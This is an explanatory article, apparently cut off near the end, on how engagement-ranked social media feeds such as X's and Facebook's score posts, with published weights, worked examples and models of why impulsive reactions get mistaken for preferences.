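# Why feeds that maximise engagement favour quick reactions, strong emotion and novelty

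## What an engagement-ranked feed is and what it can observe

A feed is the scrolling list of posts that a social platform such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or X shows when a person opens it. The simplest kind puts the newest post at the top. Most large platforms now use software to estimate how likely each viewer is to click on, like, reply to, share or linger over each post, and put the posts with the highest estimates first. Critics argue that this order favours posts that provoke a fast, heated or surprised response, whether or not those posts are true, useful or decent. Platforms reply that it shows people what they find valuable. The disagreement depends partly on how the ranking works and partly on how little a platform can observe about its viewers.

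These actions are usually called engagement. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) define engagement as an action that a user takes on an item, including a click, a like, a downvote or a few seconds of viewing. Their paper came out of a day-long workshop whose 18 participants included people from seven large platforms. Predicted engagement is a model's estimate of the probability that a given viewer will take a given action on a given item.

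### One refresh, from candidates to screen

X, formerly Twitter, publishes code for its "For You" feed. Suppose a viewer called Ana refreshes the feed. According to the description X (2026) published with its May release, the software first fetches Ana's recent actions and the list of accounts she follows. It then gathers candidate posts. Some are recent posts from the accounts she follows, and the rest come from other accounts through a similarity search. A model turns Ana's history into a long list of numbers, does the same for every post, and returns the posts whose numbers best match hers.

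Filters remove duplicates, old posts, Ana's own posts, posts she has already seen and posts by authors she has blocked. For each remaining post, another model estimates the probability that Ana will take each of fifteen actions. Most are welcome, such as liking, replying, reposting or following the author, but four are unwelcome, namely marking the post "not interested", reporting it, and muting or blocking its author. A formula, which engineers call a value model, multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results into one score. The weights for unwelcome actions are negative. Further rules lower the scores of repeated posts by one author and adjust the scores of posts from strangers. The software then sorts the posts, keeps the top ones and makes a last check for deleted posts, spam and violence.

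X released an updated version of the code in August 2026, as Pensler reported in *Auf GitHub*. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, whose writer used AI to read the code, describes how that version scores a few thousand candidate posts, selects 50 and shows 35. The other 15 are spares to replace posts that the final check removes. By that version, the model produced about sixty predictions per post.

Facebook's feed runs along the same lines. Meta, the parent company, describes collecting the recent posts from a person's friends, Pages and Groups, feeding thousands of signals into more than 100 prediction models, and combining the predictions into a "relevance score". Facebook (2021) wrote the central step as an equation:

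Y_ijt = f(x_ijt1, x_ijt2, …, x_ijtC)

Here i is the post, j is the viewer and t is the time. The x's are C characteristics, such as the people tagged in a photo or the hour it was posted, and Y_ijt is the prediction of whether viewer j will like post i. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a 2023 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, explains that the model bases its prediction on how people similar to Ana engaged with posts similar to this one. Narayanan judges that the similarities between the large platforms' systems far outweigh the differences.

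### What the platform records and what it wants to know

Platforms use engagement as a proxy for goals that no one can measure for a single post. A company may care a good deal about whether a user still opens the app next year, but nobody can trace that visit back to a choice between two posts today. The platform can see how users act on each post within moments, and the Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives this as the reason that almost every social platform ranks by those actions.

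The substitution relies on inferring what people value from what they do. Facebook calls a like a "concrete observable signal that an item has value for someone". Economists distinguish revealed preference, which is what a person's actions suggest they want, from stated preference, which is what they say they want when asked. The two often agree, but when they differ, a system built on actions follows revealed preference. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, described one such difference in 2018, in a passage that Cunningham and colleagues quote. He wrote that as posts get closer to the limit of what the rules allow, people engage with them more on average "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

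Platforms can also ask people what they value. Netflix at first recommended films by predicting how many stars, from one to five, a customer would give them. Facebook asks some users whether a post was "worth your time" and predicts the answers for other posts. Few people receive these surveys, so a model has to predict everyone else's answers. One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically correlate with the real answers at about 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match. Several participants had also found that people answer "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" noticeably differently. Stated preferences are therefore better treated as a second imperfect measure than as the truth against which to check behaviour.

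Quality is a judgement of an item that does not depend on who is looking at it, such as whether the item is accurate, informative or civil. An invented story about a film star is false even if Ana clicks on it and says it is what she wants.

Even a simple action can be ambiguous. Cunningham and colleagues point out that someone who likes a picture of a celebrity at the Grammys could like the Grammys, the artist or the dress. Most recommended posts also get no reaction at all. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, people on most platforms engage with fewer than 1 in 100 of the posts the system recommends, though on TikTok the rate is a little over 5 in 100. At a rate of 1 in 100, a screenful of 35 posts would yield about one reaction every three refreshes. If Ana doesn't react to a post, she may have disliked it, enjoyed it and moved on, or put the phone down before reaching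 it. Viewing time gives the system some further evidence, but a long pause over a post is also ambiguous. Position affects reactions too, because people pay more attention to posts near the top. If Ana reacts to the first, third and sixth posts out of ten, her reactions partly reflect where the posts were as well as her taste.

If 35 of 3,000 candidate posts reached Ana's screen, this refresh gave the platform no data on how she would have responded to the other 2,965.

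More data makes the platform less uncertain about whether Ana would react to a given post, but no number of likes can establish whether a reaction means she valued it.

### Two posts and a slot machine

The uncertainty about reactions has a standard mathematical form. Suppose a platform must choose between two posts for the top of a feed. It has shown post A 1,000 times and collected 50 likes, a rate of 5%. It has shown post B 10 times and collected none. If it always picks the post with the better record, it will pick A every time. But ten showings are very little evidence. If B's true rate were 8%, higher than A's, there would still be about a 43% chance that none of the ten viewers liked it. Because the platform never shows B again, it gets no new evidence to correct the mistake.

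Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". A gambler facing a row of machines can find out what one pays only by pulling its lever, and each pull uses up a coin that could have gone into another machine. Exploration means showing B to find out how people respond to it, even though A looks like the safer choice. A bandit algorithm is a method for making such choices repeatedly when only the chosen option yields a result.

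Exploration can lose likes. Suppose the platform shows B another 200 times. If B's true rate is 1%, the trial yields about 8 fewer likes than showing A would have. If the true rate is 8%, the trial yields about 6 more likes than A would have, and every 100 showings after that yield about 3 more than A would. A platform that expects to fill the place many thousands of times can gain likes overall even if a fair number of trials fail for each one that succeeds.

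Real feeds do run such trials. TikTok is known for its emphasis on exploration. In X's August code, JOPR found a rule that can move one post to around fifteenth or sixteenth place in the feed if the post has fewer than 1,000 views and its author has fewer than 1,000 followers. The code also contains a bandit algorithm for choosing which post to move, but it is switched off by default. All of these trials still measure only reactions. Showing B another ten thousand times would give a precise estimate of its like rate, but would not establish whether the people who liked it were glad to have seen it.

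### From newest first to predicted engagement

Facebook gave up strict chronological order in 2009, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Why Instagram wants to change your news feed*. Its early ranking formula, known outside the company as EdgeRank, multiplied three quantities: affinity, type weight and time decay. Affinity estimated how much the viewer wanted to see the poster's updates, based on factors such as whether the two had interacted recently. Type weight ranked some kinds of post above others, such as photos above plain text. Time decay lowered posts as they aged. Engineers set all of this by hand. The feed was roughly chronological, but an older post from a close friend could still appear first.

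Machine learning replaced the hand-set formula within a few years. In 2013 Lars Backstrom, the engineering manager for News Feed ranking, told the trade press that the current model had as many as 100,000 weights. Facebook's staff had stopped using the name EdgeRank about two and a half years earlier, according to MarTech's *EdgeRank Is Dead*. The model still used affinity, type and age, along with many other inputs.

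Twitter adopted a ranked feed in February 2016 and Instagram announced one the following month. Instagram's *See Posts you Care About First in your Feed* (2016) justified the change on the grounds that people were missing 70% of their feeds on average. The new order would depend on the viewer's likely interest, their relationship with the poster and how recent the post was, and at the start every post would still be there. At the time, ranking mostly rearranged posts from accounts a person had chosen to follow. TikTok's main feed barely depends on following at all, and X and Facebook now mix in posts from strangers. As the pool of posts grows, each viewer can react to a smaller share of it. Ranking also relies less on hand-made rules. X states that it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics", though the company still chooses the weights in the value model.

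Because the chronological feed came first, researchers often use it as the baseline for measuring amplification, the extra exposure that a post gets from ranking. If a post would reach 400 people in a feed ordered by time and reaches 1,200 in the ranked one, ranking has amplified it threefold. A different baseline would give a different figure. Chronological order itself favours frequent posters, since an account that posts twenty times a day takes up more of the feed than one that posts once. If the chronological feed shows only followed accounts, a stranger's post has a baseline of zero, so its amplification can't be expressed as a ratio.

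Platforms' long-running experiments comparing ranked feeds with "chronological" ones don't measure the effect of engagement ranking alone. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the time-ordered feeds usually keep some quality filters and variety rules, while the ranked feeds use many factors besides predicted engagement.

### Four levels at which a platform maximises something

People often say that platforms "maximise engagement". Cunningham and colleagues separate four things that this could mean:

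| Level | What the company tries to raise | Time span | Typical measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company goals | Headline figures for the firm or a large team | Ongoing | Daily active users, revenue |
| Team goals | The gap between users who got a team's new features and a group that did not | 6 to 12 months | Change in daily users, views or quality |
| Launch tests | The effect of one proposed change | 1 to 2 weeks | Change in clicks, views or quality |
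| Ranking formula | The score of each post for each viewer | A single refresh | Predicted clicks, predicted quality |

Companies use launch tests to decide which changes to a feed to keep. Facebook once tried showing one user's stories in order of time, whatever their individual scores, and Scientific American's *Why is THAT in my News Feed?* reports that the engineers planned to rework the feature because it reduced engagement. A company that decides within two weeks can keep changes that a longer test would have ruled out. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites Facebook's finding that sending people more notifications raised engagement in the short term but lowered it over a year. So a company can sincerely aim for long-term use and still run a formula that favours whatever gets an immediate response. Evidence about a company's goals, its launch tests or its formula therefore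 doesn't automatically apply to the other two.

### The claim in three parts

The common criticism of engagement ranking combines three claims about what it selects for. The first is that it favours posts that draw an immediate, barely considered response over posts whose worth takes time to appear. The second is that it favours posts that stir high-arousal emotions. Arousal is how activated an emotion makes a person, as distinct from how pleasant it feels. Anger and awe are high in arousal, while sadness and contentment are low. The third is that it favours novel posts, which may mean posts that the platform has shown to few people so far, posts that went up recently, or posts that surprise the viewer.

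A feed can favour quick reactions, strong emotion or novelty without favouring the other two. A formula based mostly on minutes watched might favour long, absorbing videos over ones that get a quick tap, and still favour videos that make people angry. Exploration could promote posts that few people have seen even if viewers had no taste for surprise.

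## How a feed scores a post

In symbols, the value model's score for post i and viewer j is

score_ij = w_1 × P_ij(action 1) + w_2 × P_ij(action 2) + … + w_n × P_ij(action n)

or, for short, score = sum of weight × P(action). Each P is a predicted probability and each w is a weight. In the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *How Platform Recommenders Work*, the phrase "optimizing for engagement" means having engagement terms in this sum. A company can tilt the sum towards one kind of action, as YouTube does with watch time. Facebook also varies the weights from viewer to viewer.

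*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) simulates X's ranking with a model that computes a separate number f for replies, reposts, likes and quotes. In the last step, the model converts each f, which can be any size, into a probability with the logistic function, P = 1/(1 + e^−f). An f of −4 gives a probability of 1.8%, and an f of −3 gives 4.7%. Because each action has its own f, one post can have a high chance of a reply and a low chance of a like.

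If the predictions are accurate, the score is the average number of points the post would earn each time it was shown to this viewer. Only the ratios between weights affect the order of the posts, since doubling every weight doubles every score. With a reply weight of 5 and a like weight of 0.5, a reply earns ten times as many points as a like.

### Twitter's weights in 2023

On 31 March 2023 Twitter released much of its recommendation code. Narayanan, commenting on the release for the Knight First Amendment Institute, called it the first time a major social platform had published its engagement formula. Engineers change the formula's weights often, so Twitter stored them separately from the code and published them in another file, which it had already updated once by the time Narayanan wrote.

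Social Media Today listed the positive weights: 0.5 for a predicted like, 1 for a repost and 13.5 for a reply. The largest weight, 75, applied to the probability that the viewer would reply and the author would then engage with the reply. Opening the conversation under a post and staying for at least two minutes had a weight of 10, while watching at least half of a video had a weight of only 0.005. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gives negative weights of −74 for general negative feedback and −369 for a report.

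A reply had 27 times the weight of a like, and a reply that the post's author engaged with had 150 times that of a like. Posts likely to start an exchange therefore had a large advantage, whatever the exchange was about.

Some early readers of Twitter's released code found a set of parameters for Lucene, a search tool, and read them as the weights of the main feed. *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, corrects this mistake. Twitter used those parameters to fetch candidate posts from a viewer's network, before the main ranking.

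### Facebook and the angry reaction

Five years earlier, in January 2018, Facebook had similarly announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", chiefly exchanges between friends and family. The details became public in 2021, when the Wall Street Journal and then the Washington Post reported on leaked internal documents. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* summarises the Post's findings on how the company's weights changed.

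The Journal described a points system in which a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text was worth 5, and a significant comment, message or reshare was worth 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. The Journal presented the points as an internal measure of success, so they were a company goal as well as a formula for sorting posts.

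The Post reported that, starting in 2017, Facebook's ranking counted each emoji reaction, including "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry", as five likes. If 2% of viewers would respond to a post with an angry face, that added as much to its score as likes from 10%. The formula raised the post's score even if those viewers used the angry face because they wanted to see fewer posts like it.

Facebook's own data scientists later found that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic material. The Shorenstein Center's *Social media is designed to create strong emotions* also cites this finding. According to the Post, Facebook cut the weight of every emoji reaction to that of four likes in 2018. In September 2020 it cut the angry reaction to zero and set "love" and "sad" at two likes each. An angry comment still earned points as a comment.

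### X's weights in 2026

Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter in 2022 and renamed it X, promised on 10 January 2026 to publish the new ranking code within a week and to release updates every four weeks. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) dates the first release to 20 January. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called it "redacted" in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), and worried that such releases only appear to allow an audit. The May release added a small trained model that outsiders could run and included the scoring formula, but not the values of its weights.

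X published the working weights in August, in a file that Antipov (2026) dates to the 13th in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"). Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, told TechCrunch in an interview quoted by Slashdot that people outside the company could now run some of the systems, including the ranker. Foreground Digital's *X published the real rules of reach* (2026) has the fullest list of the August weights, and JOPR and Social Media Today give matching figures for the main actions. The table compares the August weights with those from 2023, with a dash where a published list has no equivalent.

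| Predicted action | Twitter, 2023 | X, August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the author engages with | 75 | – |
| Reply to an original post by a mutual follow | – | 20 |
| Quote | – | 5 |
| Copying the link | – | 20 |
| Sending the post by direct message | – | 5 |
| Following the author | – | 4 |
| Each second of viewing | – | 0.004 |
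| "Not interested" | −74 (all negative feedback except reports) | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | in the figure above | −58.8 |
| Blocking the author | in the figure above | −31.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

The weight of an ordinary reply fell from 27 times that of a like to 10 times, and the weight of a report fell from 738 times to 468. X also began to count actions that share a post outside the feed, such as copying its link.

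Although the viewing-time weight is small, ten predicted seconds add 0.04 points, more than a 7% chance of a like adds. JOPR cautions that the real contribution depends on how the model normalises its predictions, so this arithmetic shows only that a small weight can matter when it multiplies a large quantity. In 2023 Narayanan welcomed the apparent absence of viewing time from Twitter's formula, because people can't help staring at "trashy content" that they would never choose to share. The company has since moved towards using viewing time. In October 2026 Musk said that X was working on better predictions of how long people view a post and whether they read to the end, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). X did not explain how much these predictions would count relative to likes and replies.

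The weights keep changing. Peter Mick, a commentator who reads each release with the help of an AI model, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that by early December the weight of a like had risen to 0.708 and that of "not interested" had gone from −43.2 to −55.72, in four steps. The report weight was still −234. Mick describes "not interested" as a larger penalty than before, which is true relative to a copied link, still worth 20 points. Relative to a like, the penalty has shrunk since August, from about 86 likes to about 79.

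### Why a reply has a larger weight than a like

The size of each weight depends on both how much X values the action and how often people take it, according to a comment in X's August code reported by Foreground Digital. A large weight therefore doesn't necessarily mean that X values the action highly. Similarly, Twitter first set the weights so that each kind of action would contribute a roughly equal amount to the score of an average post, according to its 2023 documentation, quoted in the *Engagement Weight Calculator*.

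Suppose the average post has a 2% chance of a like from a given viewer and a 0.1% chance of a reply. If both had a weight of 1, the like would contribute 0.02 to the score and the reply 0.001, so replies would hardly affect the order. A reply weight of 20 would make the contributions equal. Rarity is also much of the reason the report weight is so large, since a modest weight would give reports almost no influence.

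Dividing by an action's usual frequency also makes each term measure how far a post exceeds the average for that action. With the weights just given, a post that 40% of viewers would like, 20 times the usual rate, gets 0.40 points from likes. A post that 5% of viewers would reply to, 50 times the usual rate, gets 1.00 point from replies. Rare actions can exceed their average by a larger multiple because no probability can be higher than 100%. So weights that put actions on an equal footing for the average post can still favour posts that are exceptionally likely to provoke a rare response.

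Whether that is harmful depends on what the rare response means. Someone can reply to thank an author, answer a question or insult the author, and the formula gives all three replies the same weight. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports on a study of X in which replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but it was in replies that the content diverged from users' values.

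According to Mick, X now labels posts that fish for replies, and X says a labelled post gets no points for predicted replies. The public code is missing a switch that would confirm the rule is live, though Mick thinks it is probably on. A post that draws an angry argument without fishing for replies would presumably escape the label.

### Probabilities, not past reactions

JOPR explains that the weights multiply the probability that a particular viewer will act, and that the formula doesn't count the likes and reports a post has already received. Many readers were therefore mistaken when, after the August weights appeared, they divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes.

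The formula multiplies its weights by the model's predictions for each viewer, so a post's score depends on who is looking. Take a post with 1,000 likes and 3 reports. For Ana, the viewer from the earlier example, suppose the model predicts a 2% chance of a like and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a report. The like term is 0.01 and the report term is about −0.002, so the post has a positive score. Another viewer, who has reported similar posts before, might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting this one, which alone would subtract 0.234. If the weights multiplied the total counts instead, likes would add 500 points, reports would subtract 702, and the post would sink for everyone with a score of −202.

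The ratio of 468 means only that, for the same viewer and the same post, an extra 0.1 percentage points of report probability lowers the score by as much as an extra 46.8 percentage points of like probability raises it.

Past reactions still matter indirectly, because the model learns its predictions from them. JOPR also notes that a wave of coordinated reports could affect moderation or other systems outside the formula. X has also written a rule that uses counts directly to detect a pattern it calls "negativity", but the rule is switched off. By Mick's reading, it would cut the scores of strangers' posts by 70% if they had more than 7 reposts for every 100 likes, or far more link clicks than usual.

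### Two posts under the formula

This example uses X's reported August weights, but the probabilities are invented. It leaves out viewing time and every action except likes, replies and reports. Post A is a pleasant photograph of a harbour. Ana has a 6% chance of liking it and a 0.2% chance of replying. Post B is a sneer at people who live in her city. She has a 3% chance of liking it and a 2% chance of replying. We first assume she would report neither.

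Post A: 0.5 × 0.06 + 5 × 0.002 = 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.04

Post B: 0.5 × 0.03 + 5 × 0.02 = 0.015 + 0.10 = 0.115

Ana is twice as likely to like post A as post B, but B's score is almost three times as high. Nearly all of B's score comes from the chance that she will reply.

Now suppose there is a small chance that Ana will report B. At a probability of 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000, the report term subtracts 0.0702, and B falls to about 0.045 but stays ahead of A. At 0.0004 the term subtracts 0.0936, and B falls to about 0.021, behind A. One additional report in 10,000 showings is enough to change the order. Other negative feedback can do the same. If the chance of a report were zero, a 0.18% chance that Ana would tap "not interested" would put B just behind A.

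Keeping the same invented probabilities and changing only the weights gives the following results.

| Weights | Score of A, no reports | Score of B, no reports | Report probability at which B falls behind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twitter, 2023 | 0.057 | 0.285 | 0.00062 |
| X, August 2026 | 0.040 | 0.115 | 0.00032 |
| X, December 2026 | 0.052 | 0.121 | 0.00029 |

The December row is based on the assumption that an ordinary reply still has a weight of 5. With that weight, a report probability of 0.0003 puts B narrowly behind A, though it left B ahead in August. The 2023 weights favoured B the most, even without the 75-point term. If the author engaged with one in ten replies, that term would add 0.15 to B's score and only 0.015 to A's.

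Negative weights can therefore lower a provocative post's score, but only if the model predicts the objection, which is harder than predicting a like. The difference between a report probability of 0.0003 and one of 0.0004 is a single report in 10,000 showings, and the model has far fewer examples of reports to learn from. If Ana finds B unpleasant but scrolls past without reporting, muting or tapping "not interested", her dislike isn't counted in the sum. If she replies to complain, her reply is further evidence that she replies to posts like B.

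### Adjustments after the sum

JOPR traced several adjustments that the August code makes to the weighted sum before it becomes the final score. If the negative terms outweigh the positive ones, the software compresses the score into a narrow band just above zero, below every post with a positive sum. In the example, this happens to B once its report probability passes about 0.0005.

Posts from accounts that Ana doesn't follow keep 75% of their score, as do replies and reposts from accounts she does follow. If she follows A's author but not B's, B drops from 0.115 to 0.086 and still ranks above A. If B's report probability is 0.0003, its score drops from 0.045 to 0.034, and A ranks above it. When one author has several posts, the second keeps 62.5% of its score, the third about 44%, and later ones at least 25%. The rule that can lift a little-seen post by a small account also applies at this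 stage.

The bonus for mutual follows is part of the sum itself. If Ana and the photographer follow each other, the reply weight for an original post rises from 5 to 20, and A's score rises from 0.04 to 0.07. The bonus multiplies only the predicted chance of a reply, so it doesn't raise the score of a friend's photograph that Ana would enjoy but not reply to.

Multiplying a post's score does not multiply its audience by the same amount. In 2023 Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by between 2 and 4. Narayanan warned against reading this as two to four times the reach, since doubling a score may lift one post above hundreds of others and another above none. The audience also depends on how the first viewers respond and on what the system learns from their responses. Only Twitter could measure the actual effect on reach, by running an experiment.

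### Choosing the best of a thousand

The two-post example understates the effect of ranking, because a real feed chooses from hundreds or thousands of posts. Picking the top posts from a large pool selects strongly for whatever raises the score, including things unrelated to quality.

A second illustration shows how strongly. Measure score, quality and provocation in standard deviations from their averages, and suppose all three follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. About 16% of posts are then more than 1 standard deviation above average on any one of them, and about 1 in 1,000 is more than 3.1 above. Suppose also that the score has a correlation of 0.3 with quality and that everything else in it is a provocation factor independent of quality. Then

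score = 0.3 × quality + 0.954 × provocation

where 0.954 is √(1 − 0.3²), the value that keeps the score's standard deviation at 1.

In a pool of 1,000 such posts, the highest score will on average be about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The expected quality of the top-scoring post is 0.3 × 3.24, or about 1 standard deviation above the mean, and its expected provocation is 0.954 × 3.24, or about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean. Ranking by quality alone would on average select a post 3.24 standard deviations above the mean in quality. A platform could truthfully report that its ranking finds better posts than chance would, even though the top post is usually among the most provocative in the pool and only modestly better than average. About one in six top posts would be of below-average quality.

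The outcome depends on the correlation:

| Correlation of score with quality | Expected quality of the top post | Expected provocation of the top post |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 3.2 |
| −0.3 | −1.0 | 3.1 |

At a correlation of zero, the top post is, on average, no better or worse than one drawn at random. At −0.3, it is, on average, 1 standard deviation worse than the typical candidate. The correlation has to reach about 0.7 before the ranking raises quality as much as it raises provocation.

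Treating everything other than quality as provocation exaggerates provocation's role, because the rest of a real score would also reflect friendship, shared interests, humour and prediction error. If provocation accounted for only half of the remaining variance, the top post would still be about 2.2 standard deviations above average in provocation, more than twice its advantage in quality. The correlation of 0.3 is also arbitrary, and real correlations vary with the platform and the definition of quality.

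A feed shows more than one post. If it shows the 35 highest-scoring posts of the 1,000, their average score is about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, and they average 0.7 for quality and 2.1 for provocation.

A larger pool makes the selection stronger. With a correlation of 0.3, the top post from a pool of 10 is on average about 0.5 standard deviations above the mean in quality and 1.5 in provocation. For a pool of 1,000, those figures rise to about 1.0 and 3.1. When platforms add strangers' posts to the pool, the formula ranks more good posts and more extreme ones. If the correlation is negative, a larger pool lowers the expected quality of the top post, from about −0.5 with 10 candidates to −1.0 with 1,000.

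## Why impulsive reactions are read as preferences

A platform could predict perfectly what a user will do and still misjudge what they want, because people often do things they would rather not do. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to the host of a party. A guest empties a bowl of potato chips, and the host refills it, assuming the guest wants more. But the guest may have been hoping that someone would move the bowl out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

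### A fast self and a reflective self

Kleinberg and colleagues turn the comparison into a model of someone scrolling through posts one at a time, whose decisions are split between a fast self and a reflective self. If a post tempts the fast self, the person goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to keep scrolling. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, taking into account how the fast self is likely to behave. The researchers treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual preferences.

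Four numbers describe a session:

- p is the probability that a post tempts the fast self, which the paper calls "moreishness".
- q is the probability, after each post, that the reflective self is still interested.
- v is the average value of a post to the reflective self while that interest lasts.
- W is the value of whatever else the person could do in the time one post takes.

A session has a wanted stretch and an unwanted one. The wanted stretch lasts as long as the reflective self is interested. Interest ends after each post with probability 1 − q, so the stretch averages 1/(1 − q) posts, and each post is worth v − W more than the alternative. After that Ana would like to leave, but she stays for as long as posts keep tempting her fast self. The chance of at least one extra post is p, the chance of at least two is p², and so on, and the sum p + p² + p³ + … equals p/(1 − p). Each extra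 post gives her nothing and costs her W. Adding the two stretches together gives

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Both formulas apply to a user who opens the app. If the expected utility would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open it, and both figures are zero.

Suppose that W = 1, v = 2 and q = 0.9. Only the temptation changes from row to row.

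| p | Posts viewed | Unwanted posts | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 9 | 1 |
| 10/11 (about 0.909) | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Above 10/11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As the platform raises p in small steps, Ana's sessions grow from 10 posts to 20, and then she stops coming. Her utility falls with each step. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p varies, the value that maximises session length leaves the user with zero utility.

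The problem can arise even if the company isn't greedy. In the model, the platform is designed to maximise users' utility but can observe only how long they stay. A volunteer who wrote a browser plug-in to re-rank Ana's feed using her past activity would have the same difficulty.

### What session length leaves open

Better posts lengthen sessions too. With no temptation, raising q from 0.9 to about 0.93 lengthens the average session from 10 posts to 14 and raises utility from 10 to 14. Raising p from 0 to 0.8 also lengthens the average session to 14 posts but lowers utility to 6. A platform that compared the two changes by average session length would rate them equally good.

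Recording the length of every session, instead of just the average, wouldn't show how much Ana benefits either, because swapping p and q leaves the distribution of session lengths unchanged. Suppose posts are worth 3 each. With q = 0.9 and p = 0.8, Ana wants 10 posts on average and views 4 more, for a utility of 16. With q = 0.8 and p = 0.9, she wants 5 on average and views 9 more, for a utility of 1.

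Temptation and value can also rise together. A funny video may be both harder to scroll away from and more worth watching. To represent this, let v start at 2 and rise by the same amount as p, with W and q as before.

| p | v | Posts viewed | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 11 | 14 |
| 0.68 | 2.68 | 12.1 | 14.7 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 19 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 2.95 | 29 | 0.5 |

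Until p reaches about 0.68, Ana gets happier as her sessions get longer. Beyond that point, the extra value no longer makes up for the unwanted posts, and by 0.9 she is no better off than at the start, though she views almost twice as many posts. A company that had seen engagement and satisfaction rise together for years could pass the turning point and be unable to tell from its engagement figures.

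Engagement can be misleading even without temptation. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough. In the model, such posts hold the reflective self's interest for longer, but each is worth less. With p = 0, v = 1.4 and q = 0.95, Ana views 20 posts for a utility of 8, whereas 10 posts worth 2 each would have given her 10.

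Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if no posts are very tempting and all are worth about the same, a platform that maximises session length gives users nearly as much utility as it could. So their model doesn't imply that engagement ranking always harms users. Whether it does depends on which posts are available, and the platform can't find that out from session lengths.

The model leaves out habit formation, because it treats p, q and v as fixed during a session and from one visit to the next. It also assumes that Ana can estimate her own utility accurately before she opens the app. If she underestimated p, she could keep coming back even though the visits left her worse off. Some people would also dispute that only the reflective self's preferences count, since a person can plan too strictly and be glad afterwards to have given in.

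### The inversion problem

Real platforms record far more than session length, but *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) explains why more behavioural data wouldn't be enough by itself. It describes an imaginary smart pantry that learns what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner can't resist Doritos and has decided to keep a few small bags in the house. The pantry replaces them with large bags and keeps increasing its orders, each time correctly predicting that the owner will eat what it buys.

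An inversion problem is one where the goal involves a mental state that the data don't measure directly. The name comes from the natural sciences. A submarine's sonar records how long sound takes to return. To turn that time into a distance, engineers need to know how temperature, pressure and salinity affect the speed of sound in water, and recording more echoes can't replace that knowledge. Likewise, a platform needs some account of how people's wants lead them to click before it can infer those wants from their clicks.

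*The Inversion Problem* limits the argument in two ways. A company whose only goal is engagement just needs to predict people's behaviour and doesn't have to infer their preferences from it. Automatic responses are also often good, and sometimes better than deliberate ones, when people have had a lot of practice in a predictable setting. For example, Ana may like her sister's photographs without thinking, but still mean it each time.

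Some behaviour helps to separate temptation from value. The most useful is probably the decision to visit, which the reflective self makes in the two-selves model. Suppose Ana's friend Ben has better things to do with his time, so his W is 1.5. With v = 2, q = 0.9 and no temptation, both visit and view 10 posts each. When p rises to 0.8, Ana's sessions lengthen to 14 posts, but Ben's expected utility drops from 5 to −1 and he stays away. The average session among visitors has risen from 10 posts to 14, so a company that measured only visitors would count this as a success, even though total viewing has fallen from 20 posts to 14.

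Platforms can also learn from interruptions. If many people leave as soon as the app suggests a break, temptation was probably what kept them there. If autoplay increases the time people spend watching celebrity gossip far more than the time they spend watching science videos, the gossip is probably more tempting. Platforms can also survey people, as some do.

### Two Facebook algorithms compared

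If fast reactions distort what an algorithm learns, the distortion should be larger where people react faster. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, tested this with a bias that many people don't consciously want, the tendency to favour members of their own group. They write the probability of a click as

P(click) = logistic(u × (1 − b × g))

Here u is how much the viewer would value the post, g is 1 if the post comes from someone outside the viewer's group and 0 otherwise, and b is the strength of the bias, which is larger when people choose quickly. Suppose Ana would value two posts equally, with u = 1, but only one comes from her own group. She has a 73% chance of clicking on that one. Her chance of clicking on the other is 71% if b is 0.1 and 62% if b is 0.5. An algorithm that sorts by the chance of a click ranks the post from outside her group lower in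 either case, and the gap is wider when the algorithm is trained on hurried clicks.

Agan and colleagues compared Facebook's News Feed with People You May Know, which ranks suggestions for new friends. In their survey of 300 Americans, respondents described choosing a friend as more deliberate than reacting to a post on all nine measures. The differences ranged from 0.05 to 0.53 standard deviations.

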